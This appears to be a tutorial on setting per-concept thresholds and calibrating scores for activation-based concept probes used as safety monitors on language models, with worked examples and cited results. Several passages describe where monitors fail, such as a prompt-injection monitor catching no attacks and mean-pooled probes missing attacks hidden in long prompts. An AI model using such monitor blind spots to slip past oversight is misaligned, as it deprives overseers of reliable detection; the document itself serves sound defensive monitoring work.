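# Setting a separate decision threshold for each concept probe and calibrating its scores

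## What a concept detector's score and threshold do

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, called an activation, which is usually a few thousand numbers long. Activations carry information about the topic of the text and what the model is doing with it, and a small classifier can often recover that information. A concept detector, or probe, is a classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score for one concept, which is higher when the concept seems more present. Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations the model has already computed, so an operator can run a detector bank, which is a set of concept detectors, on the same activations.

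In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) built detectors for 23 concepts, including Taxation, Threaten and Payment Tools, and wrote safety rules based on them. Their rule for scams that impersonate a tax authority requires both Threaten and Taxation. If the Threaten detector misses a threat, the rule misses the scam, however well the Taxation detector works.

Someone has to choose a threshold for each concept in the bank, which is the score above which that concept's detector fires. Operators may also want to read the score as a probability ("this passage is 90% likely to contain a threat"), which takes a separate step. Both steps need a calibration set of labelled texts that developers keep out of probe training and use only to set thresholds or fit probabilities.

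### From activations to a decision

If a message says "Pay the tax you owe by tonight or officers will come to your door," the detectors for taxation and threats should fire, and the detector for medicine should not.

A probe's developers first decide where in the model to read activations. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) built probes for wrong medical answers. They recorded the activation at the last token of the question, tried every second layer and reported the best one. Rozenfeld and colleagues joined the attention outputs of consecutive middle-to-late layers into one vector per token.

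Next, the activation has to become a single number. One common way is to compute a concept vector: the mean activation over texts that contain the concept, minus the mean over texts that do not. The score is then the dot product of activation and concept vector, which is how Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, define it:

$$s_c(z) = \langle z, v_c \rangle$$

where $z$ is the activation and $v_c$ the vector for concept $c$. Multiply matching entries, add them up, and the result is large when the activation points in the concept's direction. This score has no natural unit. A concept vector twice as long doubles every score, and Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, scale theirs to length one before projecting activations onto them (they then feed the projections from all layers into a final predictor).

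A logistic probe learns its direction from labelled examples instead. It fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$, computes $w \cdot z + b$, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}}, \qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot z + b$$

The log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$. A logistic probe's score before the sigmoid is already on this scale, where 0 corresponds to an output of 0.5 and about 2.2 to an output of 0.9. Logistic and difference-of-means probes often give similar results, and Mishra and colleagues report that a difference-of-means probe roughly matched their logistic one. Other designs are more elaborate, such as the small recurrent network in *GAVEL*, but they also produce one number per concept, so choosing a threshold is the same problem.

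If the detector scores every token, the token scores must be combined into one score for the message, typically by taking the highest, the average or the last. The detector fires if the combined score exceeds the threshold. Here the message is the alarm unit, meaning that each message counts as at most one alarm. Other systems could use a token, passage, request or conversation as the alarm unit.

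### Counting right and wrong detections

A positive is a text in which the concept is present, and a negative is a text in which it is absent. A threshold places every text in one of four cells, depending on whether the text is positive or negative and which side of the threshold its score falls on.

| | Detector fires | Detector does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present (positive) | True positive (TP) | False negative, a miss (FN) |
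| Concept absent (negative) | False positive, a false alarm (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Three rates come out of this table:

- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives on which the detector fires, FP / (FP + TN).
- Recall, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of positives on which it fires, TP / (TP + FN).
- Precision is the share of firings that are correct, TP / (TP + FP).

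FPR and recall each use a single row of the table. Precision uses both rows, so it also depends on the base rate, the share of texts in a stream that contain the concept. A detector's precision is lower on a stream where the concept is rarer, even if its FPR and recall are the same.

Raising the threshold can lower the false-positive rate and recall but never raise them, so choosing a threshold means choosing how much recall to give up for a lower false-positive rate. A threshold of 2.5, for example, is meaningful only together with the false-positive rate it produces. *IdeaLens* (2026), which describes a detector that works on text rather than on activations, makes the same point.

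### Ranking, deciding and stating a probability

Papers on probes mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver-operating-characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counted as half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

with $S^+$ the score of a random positive and $S^-$ that of a random negative. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

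AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score, adding ten to it or passing it through the logistic function leaves AUROC unchanged. But any of these transformations changes which texts pass a fixed threshold and makes it wrong to read the score as a probability. This is the basic reason a detector can rank texts well while its threshold and stated probabilities are poor.

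Deciding is also harder than ranking because AUROC averages over all pairs of positives and negatives, whereas a threshold with few false alarms depends on the small group of negatives with the highest scores. Gao tested monitors that combine activations with visible features of the text. On two benchmarks they reached AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, but at thresholds locked beforehand for a 5% false-alarm budget, they caught only 64.2% and 71.9% of positives. On a third benchmark, of prompt-injection attacks on tool-using agents, an activation monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 positives. This last result is weaker evidence, since Gao had required at least 40 positives in advance and labels the test as insufficiently supported. In an exploratory case Gao reports, AUROC fell while the alarms at a 10% budget became more useful, so the detector with the higher AUROC may not be the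 better one to deploy.

A probability is calibrated when it matches how often the concept is present among texts given that value. For a detector $\hat f$ and a label $Y$ that equals 1 when the concept is present, this means $\Pr(Y = 1 \mid \hat f(X) = p) = p$ for every $p$. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, give the example of a classifier that outputs 0.9 on a group of cases of which only 80% are positive, so it is over-confident by 0.1 at that level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts texts into bins by stated probability and averages the gap between stated probability and observed frequency.

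A detector can do well on calibration or ranking without doing well on the other. In a stream where 1% of texts concern taxation, a detector that returns 0.01 for every text is perfectly calibrated but useless, with an AUROC of 0.5. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a compliance detector on domains other than the one it was fitted on and found the opposite problem. AUROC hardly changed (0.952 to 0.943), but the ECE of the detector's rescaled scores rose from 0.023 to 0.156.

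*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits a classifier's expected loss into two terms. Refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible re-mapping of the outputs, and it measures how well the classifier tells the classes apart. Calibration error is the loss that this re-mapping removes. Given enough labelled texts, re-mapping a probe's scores after training can therefore fix bad calibration without changing the probe, but it can't fix a probe that tells the classes apart poorly.

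### The running example: Medicine, Taxation and Threat

The three detectors below and all their numbers are invented. Normal(a, b) means a bell curve with mean a and standard deviation b.

| Concept | Base rate | Scores of negatives | Scores of positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 20% | Normal(0, 1) | Normal(3, 1) | 0.983 |
| Taxation | 1% | Normal(0, 1) | Normal(3, 1) | 0.983 |
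| Threat | 0.1% | Normal(1, 1.5) | Normal(5.5, 1.5) | 0.983 |

In a stream of 100,000 texts, 20,000 concern medicine, 1,000 concern taxation and 100 contain a threat.

For Medicine and Taxation, the difference between a random positive and a random negative score is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. The AUROC is the probability that this difference exceeds zero, which is $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2}) = 0.983$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Threat, the mean difference is 4.5 and the standard deviation is $1.5\sqrt{2}$, which gives the same ratio and so the same AUROC. The Threat curves are the Medicine curves after multiplying every score by 1.5 and adding 1. The three detectors therefore rank equally well. Medicine and Taxation differ only in base rate, while Threat differs from both in base rate and scale.

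Bell curves are a simplification, and they fit negatives better than positives. On a set of image data, Goldberg and colleagues found that the token scores of negatives were roughly normal around zero, while those of positives had a long upper tail. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of tokens that carried the concept scored above the 98th percentile of the negatives. Those are scores of single tokens, before they are combined, but real positives will often be messier than the ones in the table.

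### Why an output of 0.9 need not mean 90%

A logistic probe returns numbers between 0 and 1, and its training loss is lowest on average when those numbers equal the true probabilities. Trained probes vary widely in how close they come, so their calibration has to be measured. Mishra and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of their probes on four language models and four styles of writing. The average was 0.341, and all 16 combinations were at 0.19 or above, while a well-calibrated classifier conventionally has an ECE of 0.05 or less. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), by contrast, reports ECEs of 0.010 or lower for linear probes on four sources of text.

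Balanced training data are the simplest cause to work through. If a concept is rare, a random sample contains few positives, so developers often train on about as many positives as negatives. The probe then learns probabilities for a world in which half of all texts contain the concept. Bayes' rule in odds form gives the consequence:

$$\text{odds given the score} = \text{likelihood ratio of the score} \times \text{base-rate odds}$$

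In balanced training the base-rate odds are 1, so an output of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, means that the score is nine times as common among positives as among negatives. Suppose that probes that are correct on their balanced data run on the streams of the running example, and that positives and negatives each look as they did in training. The odds for a score of 0.9 are then 9 times the concept's base-rate odds. For Medicine the base-rate odds are 20 to 80, which gives $9 \times 0.25 = 2.25$, a probability of 69%. For Taxation, $9 \times 1/99$ gives 8.3%, and for Threat, $9 \times 1/999$ gives 0.9%. These probabilities differ only because the concepts have different base rates.

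That cannot explain what went wrong for Mishra and colleagues, whose training and test sets were both half positive. Overfitting in high dimensions is a more likely cause. According to Rozenfeld and colleagues, an activation in a model with 7 to 8 billion parameters contains 3,000 to 8,000 numbers. Probe training sets are often much smaller. Mishra and colleagues trained on 800 statements, and the method of Beaglehole and colleagues can work with as few as 64 labelled prompts. With more dimensions than texts, a flat boundary can usually separate the training positives from the training negatives perfectly, even if the labels are partly noise. Once it does, making the weights larger always lowers the training loss further. As Bai and colleagues point out, logistic regression then has no finite solution, and approximate solutions with large weights return values close to 0 or 1 for almost everything.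 Such a probe gives these extreme scores even to new texts that it misclassifies.

More data reduces over-confidence but does not eliminate it. Bai and colleagues prove that unregularised logistic regression is over-confident even when the logistic model is true and texts far outnumber dimensions. The excess confidence is roughly proportional to $d/n$, the number of dimensions divided by the number of texts. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, and activations may not be normally distributed, so the result is more reliable for the direction of the error than for its size.

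Regularisation is the standard way to limit over-confidence. An L2 penalty adds the sum of squared weights to the loss, which keeps the weights small and pulls the outputs towards 0.5. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) analyses how a suitable penalty mitigates over-confidence. If the penalty is too strong, the outputs move too close to 0.5 and the probe becomes under-confident. AUROC does not reveal this if all the weights shrink by the same factor, because the ranking stays the same. Berta and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of high-dimensional logistic regression, that calibration error and refinement error reach their minimum at different penalty strengths. Mishra and colleagues used an L2 penalty at one fixed strength, and their probes were still badly calibrated.

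A wrong base rate adds the same constant to the log-odds of every text, while over-confidence from large weights roughly multiplies the log-odds by a factor above one. Platt scaling can correct both errors because it fits a linear function of the log-odds on the calibration set. Isotonic regression, the main alternative, fits a rising step function for cases where a straight line doesn't fit well.

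## Why one threshold for every concept misleads

Using one threshold for every concept in a detector bank works badly, although a single number is simplest to choose and maintain. The detectors' scores are on different scales, some detectors separate positives from negatives better than others, and the concepts have different base rates. Rescaling the scores removes only the difference in scale.

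### One threshold on 100,000 texts

Suppose an operator of the three invented detectors wants an FPR of 1%. On the Medicine detector, 1% of negatives score above 2.33, so the operator uses 2.33 as the threshold for all three. The first three rows below show the results on 100,000 texts, and the last row shows the results for Threat with its own threshold.

| Detector and threshold | FPR | Recall | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
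|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 15,000 | 800 | 95% |
| Taxation, 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 750 | 990 | 43% |
| Threat, 2.33 | 18.8% | 98% | 98 | about 18,800 | 0.5% |
| Threat, 4.49 | 1% | 75% | 75 | 999 | 7% |

Threat's negatives have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so a threshold of 2.33 is only 0.89 standard deviations above their mean, and 18.8% of a bell curve lies above that point. The top 1% starts 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, at $1 + 1.5 \times 2.326 = 4.49$. Raising the threshold to 4.49 removes about 17,800 false alarms but misses 23 of the 98 threats detected at 2.33.

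At the shared threshold, Threat has the highest recall of the three, even though the threshold is placed worse for Threat than for any other concept in the bank. An operator who looked only at recall would think it was placed best for Threat.

### What rescaling fixes

Standardising is a common way to put scores on one scale. For each concept $c$, the operator subtracts the mean $\mu_c$ of the negatives' scores and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma_c$:

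$$s' = \frac{s - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Threat's scores then follow the same curves as those of Medicine and Taxation, and a shared threshold of 2.33 gives all three detectors an FPR of 1% and a recall of 75%.

But this is the same as using separate thresholds of 2.33, 2.33 and 4.49 on the raw scores. Estimating $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ also takes labelled negatives for each concept, so the operator still has to calibrate each detector. And the false positive rate is 1% for every concept only because the negatives all follow bell curves. If one concept's negatives had a heavier upper tail, more than 1% of them could still score above 2.33.

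Scores that already run from 0 to 1 can have the same problem. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) compares two image detectors that both output confidences. To keep misses to 5% of fires and smoke plumes, one needed a threshold of 0.277 and the other 0.420, so the usual default of 0.5 was too high for both.

Rescaling can't help a detector that separates the classes poorly. Suppose a weaker detector replaces the Taxation detector, and its negatives follow Normal(0, 1) while its positives follow Normal(1, 1). Its AUROC is $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) = 0.76$. Its negatives are already on the standard scale, so a threshold of 2.33 gives an FPR of 1%, but recall is only 9%. To get back to 75% recall, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.33, and the detector would then fire on 37% of negatives, producing nearly 37,000 false alarms for 750 correct ones.

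Real probes differ by at least this much, even when developers build them the same way. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) trained logistic probes for 17 concepts on three language models, with 1,400 training passages per concept. The probes for six concepts, including academic tone and planning, had AUROCs above 0.90. Six more, including toxicity and frustration, scored between 0.70 and 0.90, and the remaining five, including hedging and causation, were close to chance.

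Some of that spread probably comes from the negatives. For all five near-chance concepts, the negatives were rewritten copies of the positive passages with the telltale words removed or replaced. For the six easiest concepts, they came from different sources, which makes the test easier. A detector's measured quality therefore depends on the negatives used to test it as well as on the concept.

Probe quality also varies with the language model. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports results for 25 probes, one per reasoning task, that each distinguish two kinds of internal state. AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.92 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and from 0.52 to 0.93 on Qwen 2.5 7B. These probes are for tasks rather than concepts, but they show how much probes built with the same method can vary in quality.

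### How precision depends on the base rate

After standardisation, the probes for Medicine, Taxation and Threat have the same FPR and recall, but their precision is still 95%, 43% and 7%, entirely because their base rates differ.

Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the FPR. In a stream of $N$ texts there are $\pi N$ positives, of which the detector catches $\pi r N$. There are $(1-\pi)N$ negatives, and it fires on $(1-\pi) f N$ of them. Dividing the correct firings by all firings cancels $N$:

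$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

This is Bayes' rule applied to the event that the detector fires. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, derive the four cells of the detection table in the same way. In odds, it takes the same form as the earlier rule for a single score:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1 - \text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

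At its threshold, the detector has a ratio $r/f$ of 75 for all three concepts. Medicine has base-rate odds of 20 to 80, so its precision odds are $0.25 \times 75 = 18.75$, which is a precision of 95%. The precision odds are $75/99 = 0.76$ for Taxation and $75/999 = 0.075$ for Threat, which give precisions of 43% and 7%. For half of the threat alarms to be correct, $r/f$ would have to be 999, about 13 times its current value.

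It is harder to say how widely base rates vary in practice, because benchmarks usually fix the mix of positives and negatives in advance. Agarwal's test sets, for example, contain 300 positives and 300 negatives for every concept. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 features with base frequencies from 0.0005 to 0.4. With $r/f$ at 75, precision would be 98% at the top of that range and under 4% at the bottom. Those frequencies are assumed, not measured from real text, so operators have to estimate base rates from the stream they monitor.

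One response is to set higher thresholds for rare concepts. *Adaptive Thresholding for Multi-Label Classification via Global-Local Signal Fusion* (2025) describes a method that raises the threshold as labels get rarer. This can increase precision, but it lowers recall.

### Equal false-positive rates, equal precision and equal recall

An operator who wants to treat all concepts alike has to choose which metrics to equalize, because recall, FPR and precision can't in general all be equal across concepts. If two detectors have the same recall and the same FPR, then $r/f$ is the same for both, and by the odds formula different base rates give different precision. All three metrics can match only if the base rates happen to be equal, the detectors never fire on a negative, or the detectors catch no positives, and these cases are of little practical use.

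The next table compares two policies for the running example. In the first, every detector has an FPR of 1%. In the second, the operator raises the thresholds for Taxation and Threat until their precision matches Medicine's 95%.

| Policy | Rate | Medicine | Taxation | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal FPR | FPR | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| | Recall | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| | Precision | 95% | 43% | 7% |
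| Equal precision | FPR | 1% | 0.014% | 0.0004% |
| | Recall | 75% | 26% | 7% |
| | Precision | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Requiring equal precision raises Threat's threshold from 4.49 to about 7.7, and the detector then catches 7 of 100 threats. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that scores follow bell curves, because they come from the far end of the tail. Checking a false positive rate of 0.0004% on real text would take millions of negative examples.

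Choosing thresholds for equal recall gives the same thresholds here as choosing them for equal FPR, but only because the three detectors rank examples equally well. With the weaker Taxation detector, setting each threshold for 75% recall gives an FPR of 37% for Taxation and 1% for each of the other two.

Each concept's detector has a single threshold, so the operator can fix only one of the three rates, and the detector's quality and the base rate determine the other two. Which rate to fix depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If a person reviews every alarm, low precision wastes most of their time. If a missed threat could get someone hurt, 7% precision may be acceptable, since it means reading about 14 alarms for each real threat. Fixing the FPR has a practical advantage, because it doesn't change with the base rate as long as the negatives stay similar.

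### How averages hide a failing concept

Operators with many detectors like to summarise them in one number, which can hide a bad threshold. If 22 of 23 detectors have an FPR of 1% and the other has Threat's 18.8%, the average FPR is 1.8%, which looks like a small overshoot.

Setting the threshold from pooled data has a similar effect. If the operator pools the negative scores of Medicine, Taxation and Threat and takes the value that 1% of them exceed, the threshold is 3.87. Threat's scores have the widest spread, so they largely determine this value. The pooled FPR is 1%, as intended, but Threat's own FPR is 2.8%, and it produces nearly all the false alarms. Medicine and Taxation almost never produce false alarms, but their recall drops from 75% to 19%.

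The same thing happens with real detectors. As one of their baselines, Rozenfeld and colleagues trained a classifier on activations for each of nine kinds of misuse. The FPR averaged 7% across the nine but was 35% for phishing. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written code whose single threshold was set for an FPR of 1% on development data. On older code from public repositories, one version's FPR ranged from 0.16% for Go to 1.42% for PHP.

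Gao found a more extreme gap between groups of agent tasks. A monitor that used only visible features had an FPR of 2.67% overall and 14.29% on tasks in the messaging app Slack. The monitor raised only two false alarms, both in Slack, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Even so, Gao is right that keeping the overall FPR below a limit does not keep every group's FPR below it.

Averages of the F1 score hide different failures. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

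$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Micro-F1 adds up the counts over all concepts and computes a single F1, so common concepts dominate it. With each detector at its own 1% threshold, micro-F1 in the running example is 0.80. If the operator switches the Threat detector off, the bank misses every threat, but micro-F1 rises to 0.82 because removing 999 false alarms outweighs losing the 75 threats it used to catch.

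Macro-F1 is the average of the concepts' F1 scores, so every concept counts equally. It correctly falls when Threat is switched off, from 0.50 to 0.46, but in a bank of 23 detectors the same change would lower it by only 0.006.

*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports a case in which the two averages diverge. On a set of Reuters news articles, one version of the classifier always predicted the common label for company earnings, and it scored 41.6% on micro-F1 but only 10.9% on macro-F1. Judging each label separately raised macro-F1 to 38.2%, while micro-F1 hardly changed.

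Choosing thresholds by macro-F1 causes a separate problem. Lipton and colleagues prove that if a detector carries no information, the threshold with the best expected F1 makes it fire on everything, because this gives full recall and precision can't rise above the base rate anyway. They observed this when assigning 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles. With thresholds tuned for macro-F1, the system assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of all test articles, and this wasn't apparent from the overall score.

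Precision, recall and alarm counts for each concept reveal all of these failures. A bank of 23 detectors needs a table of 23 rows, which is short enough to read.

### When a shared threshold makes sense

The best argument for sharing a threshold is a shortage of labelled texts. *IdeaLens*, the text detector, covers eight formats of writing and has 10,000 human-written calibration documents for each. Its developers set a threshold only if they expect at least 25 false positives above it. Pooling all 80,000 documents allows a target FPR as low as 0.03%, while the lowest possible target with a separate threshold for each format is 0.25%. The same arithmetic applies to concepts, so an operator who needs a very low FPR may have enough data only for a threshold shared across concepts.

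Separate thresholds can also overfit. When an operator tries many thresholds on a small sample and keeps the best, its score is often partly due to luck, and it does worse on new texts. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse and show that F1 is especially prone to it. In their example, a detector carries no information, so its highest-scoring text is a positive with probability equal to the base rate $\pi$. When that text is a positive, a threshold that flags only that text has perfect precision on the sample and can get a higher F1 there than the threshold that is truly best. This risk doesn't shrink with more data until the sample size reaches about $(1-\pi)/\pi^2$, which is 20 texts for Medicine's base rate, 9,900 for Taxation's, and almost a million for Threat's. Informative detectors should need fewer texts, but rare concepts will still be the hardest to tune.

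This applies much less to thresholds set for a fixed FPR, because they require only negatives, and rare concepts have plenty of those. Recall is still hard to measure. A random sample of 10,000 texts from the running example contains about ten threats, so each missed threat lowers measured recall by about ten percentage points.

Another reason to share one threshold across concepts is that it takes less upkeep. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested 23 concepts on four language models, so setting a threshold for each concept on each model would mean maintaining 92. A new probe or a new version of a language model can make some of them obsolete, and someone has to check for this.

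Older work on audio tagging suggests that separate thresholds can still be worthwhile. In *Fast Threshold Optimization for Multi-Label Audio Tagging Using Surrogate Gradient Learning*, Pellegrini and Masquelier (2021) compared one default threshold with a separate threshold for each sound. On AudioSet, which has 527 tags, micro-F1 rose from 50.7% to 54.9%. The tuned thresholds had scored 56.7% on the clips used to tune them, so there was some overfitting, but this 1.8-point drop was less than half the 4.2-point gain over the default. On a smaller dataset with 17 tags and only 488 clips for tuning, micro-F1 rose from 59.0% to 62.0% and macro-F1 from 53.4% to 62.5%. The larger gain in macro-F1 suggests that the default threshold had hurt results most for the less common sounds. Tuning for F1 adjusts for scale, quality and base rate all at once, so these results don't show how much of the gain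 came from each.

An operator can also compromise between one threshold and many by standardising the scores, then sharing a threshold only among detectors whose scores on negatives have similar tails. Another option is to borrow data from related concepts when a concept has too few labels. Sharing a threshold is safer with calibrated probabilities than with raw scores, because calibration has already accounted for each concept's scale and base rate.

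## Choosing the calibration texts and the unit an alarm counts

An FPR is a share of something, and in the running example that something has been a text. In use, a detector reads a long run of tokens that an operator can divide into sentences, messages or whole conversations, and the same threshold gives a different FPR for each. The FPR also depends on which negatives the operator measures it on. So four decisions come before any threshold:

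1. Fix the alarm unit, such as a message or a conversation.
2. Choose how the token scores in a unit combine into one score.
3. Collect negatives and positives for each concept, in that same unit.
4. Split them by source, so that texts with a common origin all go to probe training, all to calibration or all to testing.

### The alarm unit

The unit should usually be whatever someone has to deal with after a false alarm. If a reviewer reads a whole conversation whenever one of its messages sets off a detector, the unit is the conversation. Gao makes this point about agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Operators have to deal with false alarms per task, while developers usually validate monitors on single rows of a dataset.

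Suppose a negative conversation gives the detector $n$ chances to fire, each with probability $p$. If the chances are independent, the detector stays silent on all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$\text{FPR per unit} = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 5%, this comes to 22.6% for five chances, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty.

Messages in one conversation share a topic and an author, so independence is rarely a good assumption. Without it, only bounds remain:

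$$p \le \text{FPR per unit} \le \min(1, np)$$

The lower bound holds because the detector fires on the conversation whenever it fires on the first message. The FPRs per message and per conversation are equal if the detector always fires on all the messages or on none. The upper bound is the sum of the messages' probabilities, and the FPR per conversation reaches it if the detector never fires on more than one message in a conversation. For ten messages at 5% each, the FPR per conversation could be from 5% to 50%.

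In the running example, the Taxation detector has an FPR of 1% per message at a threshold of 2.33. If messages are independent, the same threshold gives an FPR of 18% per conversation of 20 messages. Lowering that to 1% would then take a threshold of 3.29, at which the detector catches only 39% of conversations with a single message about tax. If scores within a conversation rise and fall together, a lower threshold would be enough.

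The operator has to compute one score for each negative conversation and set the threshold from those scores, because the FPR per message doesn't show which case applies and, as Gao notes, more data of the same kind wouldn't either. If a conversation's score is its highest message score, the sample already reflects any dependence between its messages.

*SwarmReconGuard* (2026), which describes a detector of network reconnaissance, follows this rule. The detector's threshold is based on the maximum score from each of 299 harmless streams of web traffic. The guarantee covers one alarm decision per stream, and only for streams of comparable length. A concept detector would have more chances to fire on conversations longer than those in the calibration set, so its FPR would be higher.

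Some units contain both harmful and harmless material. A conversation with one threat and 19 harmless messages is positive, but the detector may fire on a harmless message and miss the threat. The simplest rule counts that as a hit, which is reasonable if the reviewer will read the whole conversation. Gao scored safe and unsafe material separately in a test where each case consisted of ten attempts at one task. The highest score among a case's safe attempts counted towards false alarms, and the highest among its unsafe attempts counted towards detections. Of the 82 cases, 31 contributed to both rates.

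### From token scores to one score per unit

The usual ways to pool token scores (the mean, the last token and the maximum) fail on different texts. Mean pooling uses every token but dilutes short signals. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token message carry a threat and score 5 points above the rest, the mean rises by only 0.05. Last-token pooling uses a single activation, which in a model that reads from left to right can draw on the whole text but may retain little about a remark made much earlier. The maximum preserves a short signal wherever it occurs, but every extra token is another chance for a false alarm, so the compounding formula applies to tokens as well as messages.

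Goldberg and colleagues compared these options in their study of "SuperActivators", their name for the few tokens with extremely high scores for a concept. Their main tests covered three image datasets (COCO, Pascal and OpenSurfaces) and three text datasets: school essays (PERSUADE), software reviews (El Capitan) and Reddit comments (GoEmotions). The activations came from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct for both images and text, CLIP for images, and Qwen3-Embedding-4B for text. For each concept and each pooling method, they chose the layer and threshold with the best F1 on validation data. These are the test results for linear probes on the Llama model:

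| Dataset | Last token | Mean | Best method other than maximum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Pascal | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The alternatives also included asking the model directly whether the concept was present, which came second on COCO, and training a separate probe on one summary vector per sample. The maximum beat the best alternative by 6 to 14 points.

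This may be because most tokens that carry a concept score like background, but most images that contain the concept have at least one token above the 98th percentile of the negatives. One such token is enough to raise the image's maximum score above that percentile. In OpenSurfaces, only about 40% of a concept's tokens score that high, and the share is generally lower for text. For most concepts, F1 peaked when only the top 5 to 10% of the concept's own tokens exceeded the threshold.

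The 98th percentile of token scores would still be a poor threshold for whole texts. Since 2% of negative tokens exceed it, 87% of negative texts with 100 tokens would contain at least one such token if token scores were independent.

These results are weaker evidence for detectors with a tight false-alarm limit, because Goldberg and colleagues tuned thresholds for F1 rather than for a fixed FPR. iSarcasm, a partly synthetic dataset, was an exception, with the maximum coming first in only one of eight combinations of model and probe type. Its negatives include sincere rewrites of the sarcastic posts, so they are unusually close to the positives. Goldberg and colleagues suspect artefacts of the text generation but say the cause is unclear.

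Text length can matter more than the choice between mean and maximum. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for cyberattack requests on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, using some prompts close to a million tokens long. A mean-pooled linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. A probe that added up the maxima of 20 learned token scores raised too many false alarms on long prompts, firing on 82% of long ordinary prompts but only 1.1% of short ones. The probe they selected for further experiments computes a weighted average over each ten-token window and uses the highest one. It missed 3% of long attacks and fired on 1.2% of long ordinary prompts. Averaging within a window reduces the effect of single odd tokens, and using the highest window keeps the rest of a long prompt from diluting the score of a short attack within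 it.

### What each kind of negative measures

Ordinary traffic is the natural source of negatives for setting a threshold, because its FPR predicts how many false alarms an operator will get, but only if that traffic resembles the operator's own. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports thresholds that flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, another such collection, the same thresholds flagged 2.0 to 3.6%. Resetting them to flag 1% there raised the number of test requests the linear probe missed from 270 to 326 out of 344.

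If traffic comes from several sources, an operator can compute a threshold for each and use the highest. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) applies this to detecting watermarks, which are statistical marks hidden in a model's text. A threshold set for a 1% FPR on one model's unmarked text flagged 4.7% of human text and 4.5% of text from a fine-tuned version of the model. The highest of four thresholds, one per source, kept the FPR near 1% on every source with a modest loss of recall. The source with the highest threshold differed between watermarked models, so an operator can't calibrate only on the source that seems hardest.

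Near-miss negatives lack the concept but resemble texts that contain it. For Taxation, they might be questions about customs fees or bookkeeping. The FPR on these texts measures how well the detector separates them from texts that do contain the concept. The operator can't use it to predict the number of alarms without knowing how common these texts are.

Suppose 2% of Taxation's negatives are near misses with scores that follow Normal(1.5, 1), while the rest keep the old distribution. At a threshold of 2.33, the detector fires on 20% of near misses but only 1.4% of all negatives. If near misses made up half of the calibration negatives, a 1% FPR target would raise the threshold to 3.56. Recall would fall from 75% to 29%, and the FPR on actual traffic would be 0.06%, far below the target. It is better to set the threshold on ordinary traffic and report the near-miss FPR separately.

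*MIRAGE* (2026) describes such a check for a probe that detects encoded content in an agent's output. The probe's threshold of 0.307 came from answers to ordinary instructions. Harmless discussions of encoding all scored below it, with the highest score, 0.264, going to an explanation of a type of login token. That result is for one language model, and two others needed thresholds calibrated on their own harmless traffic.

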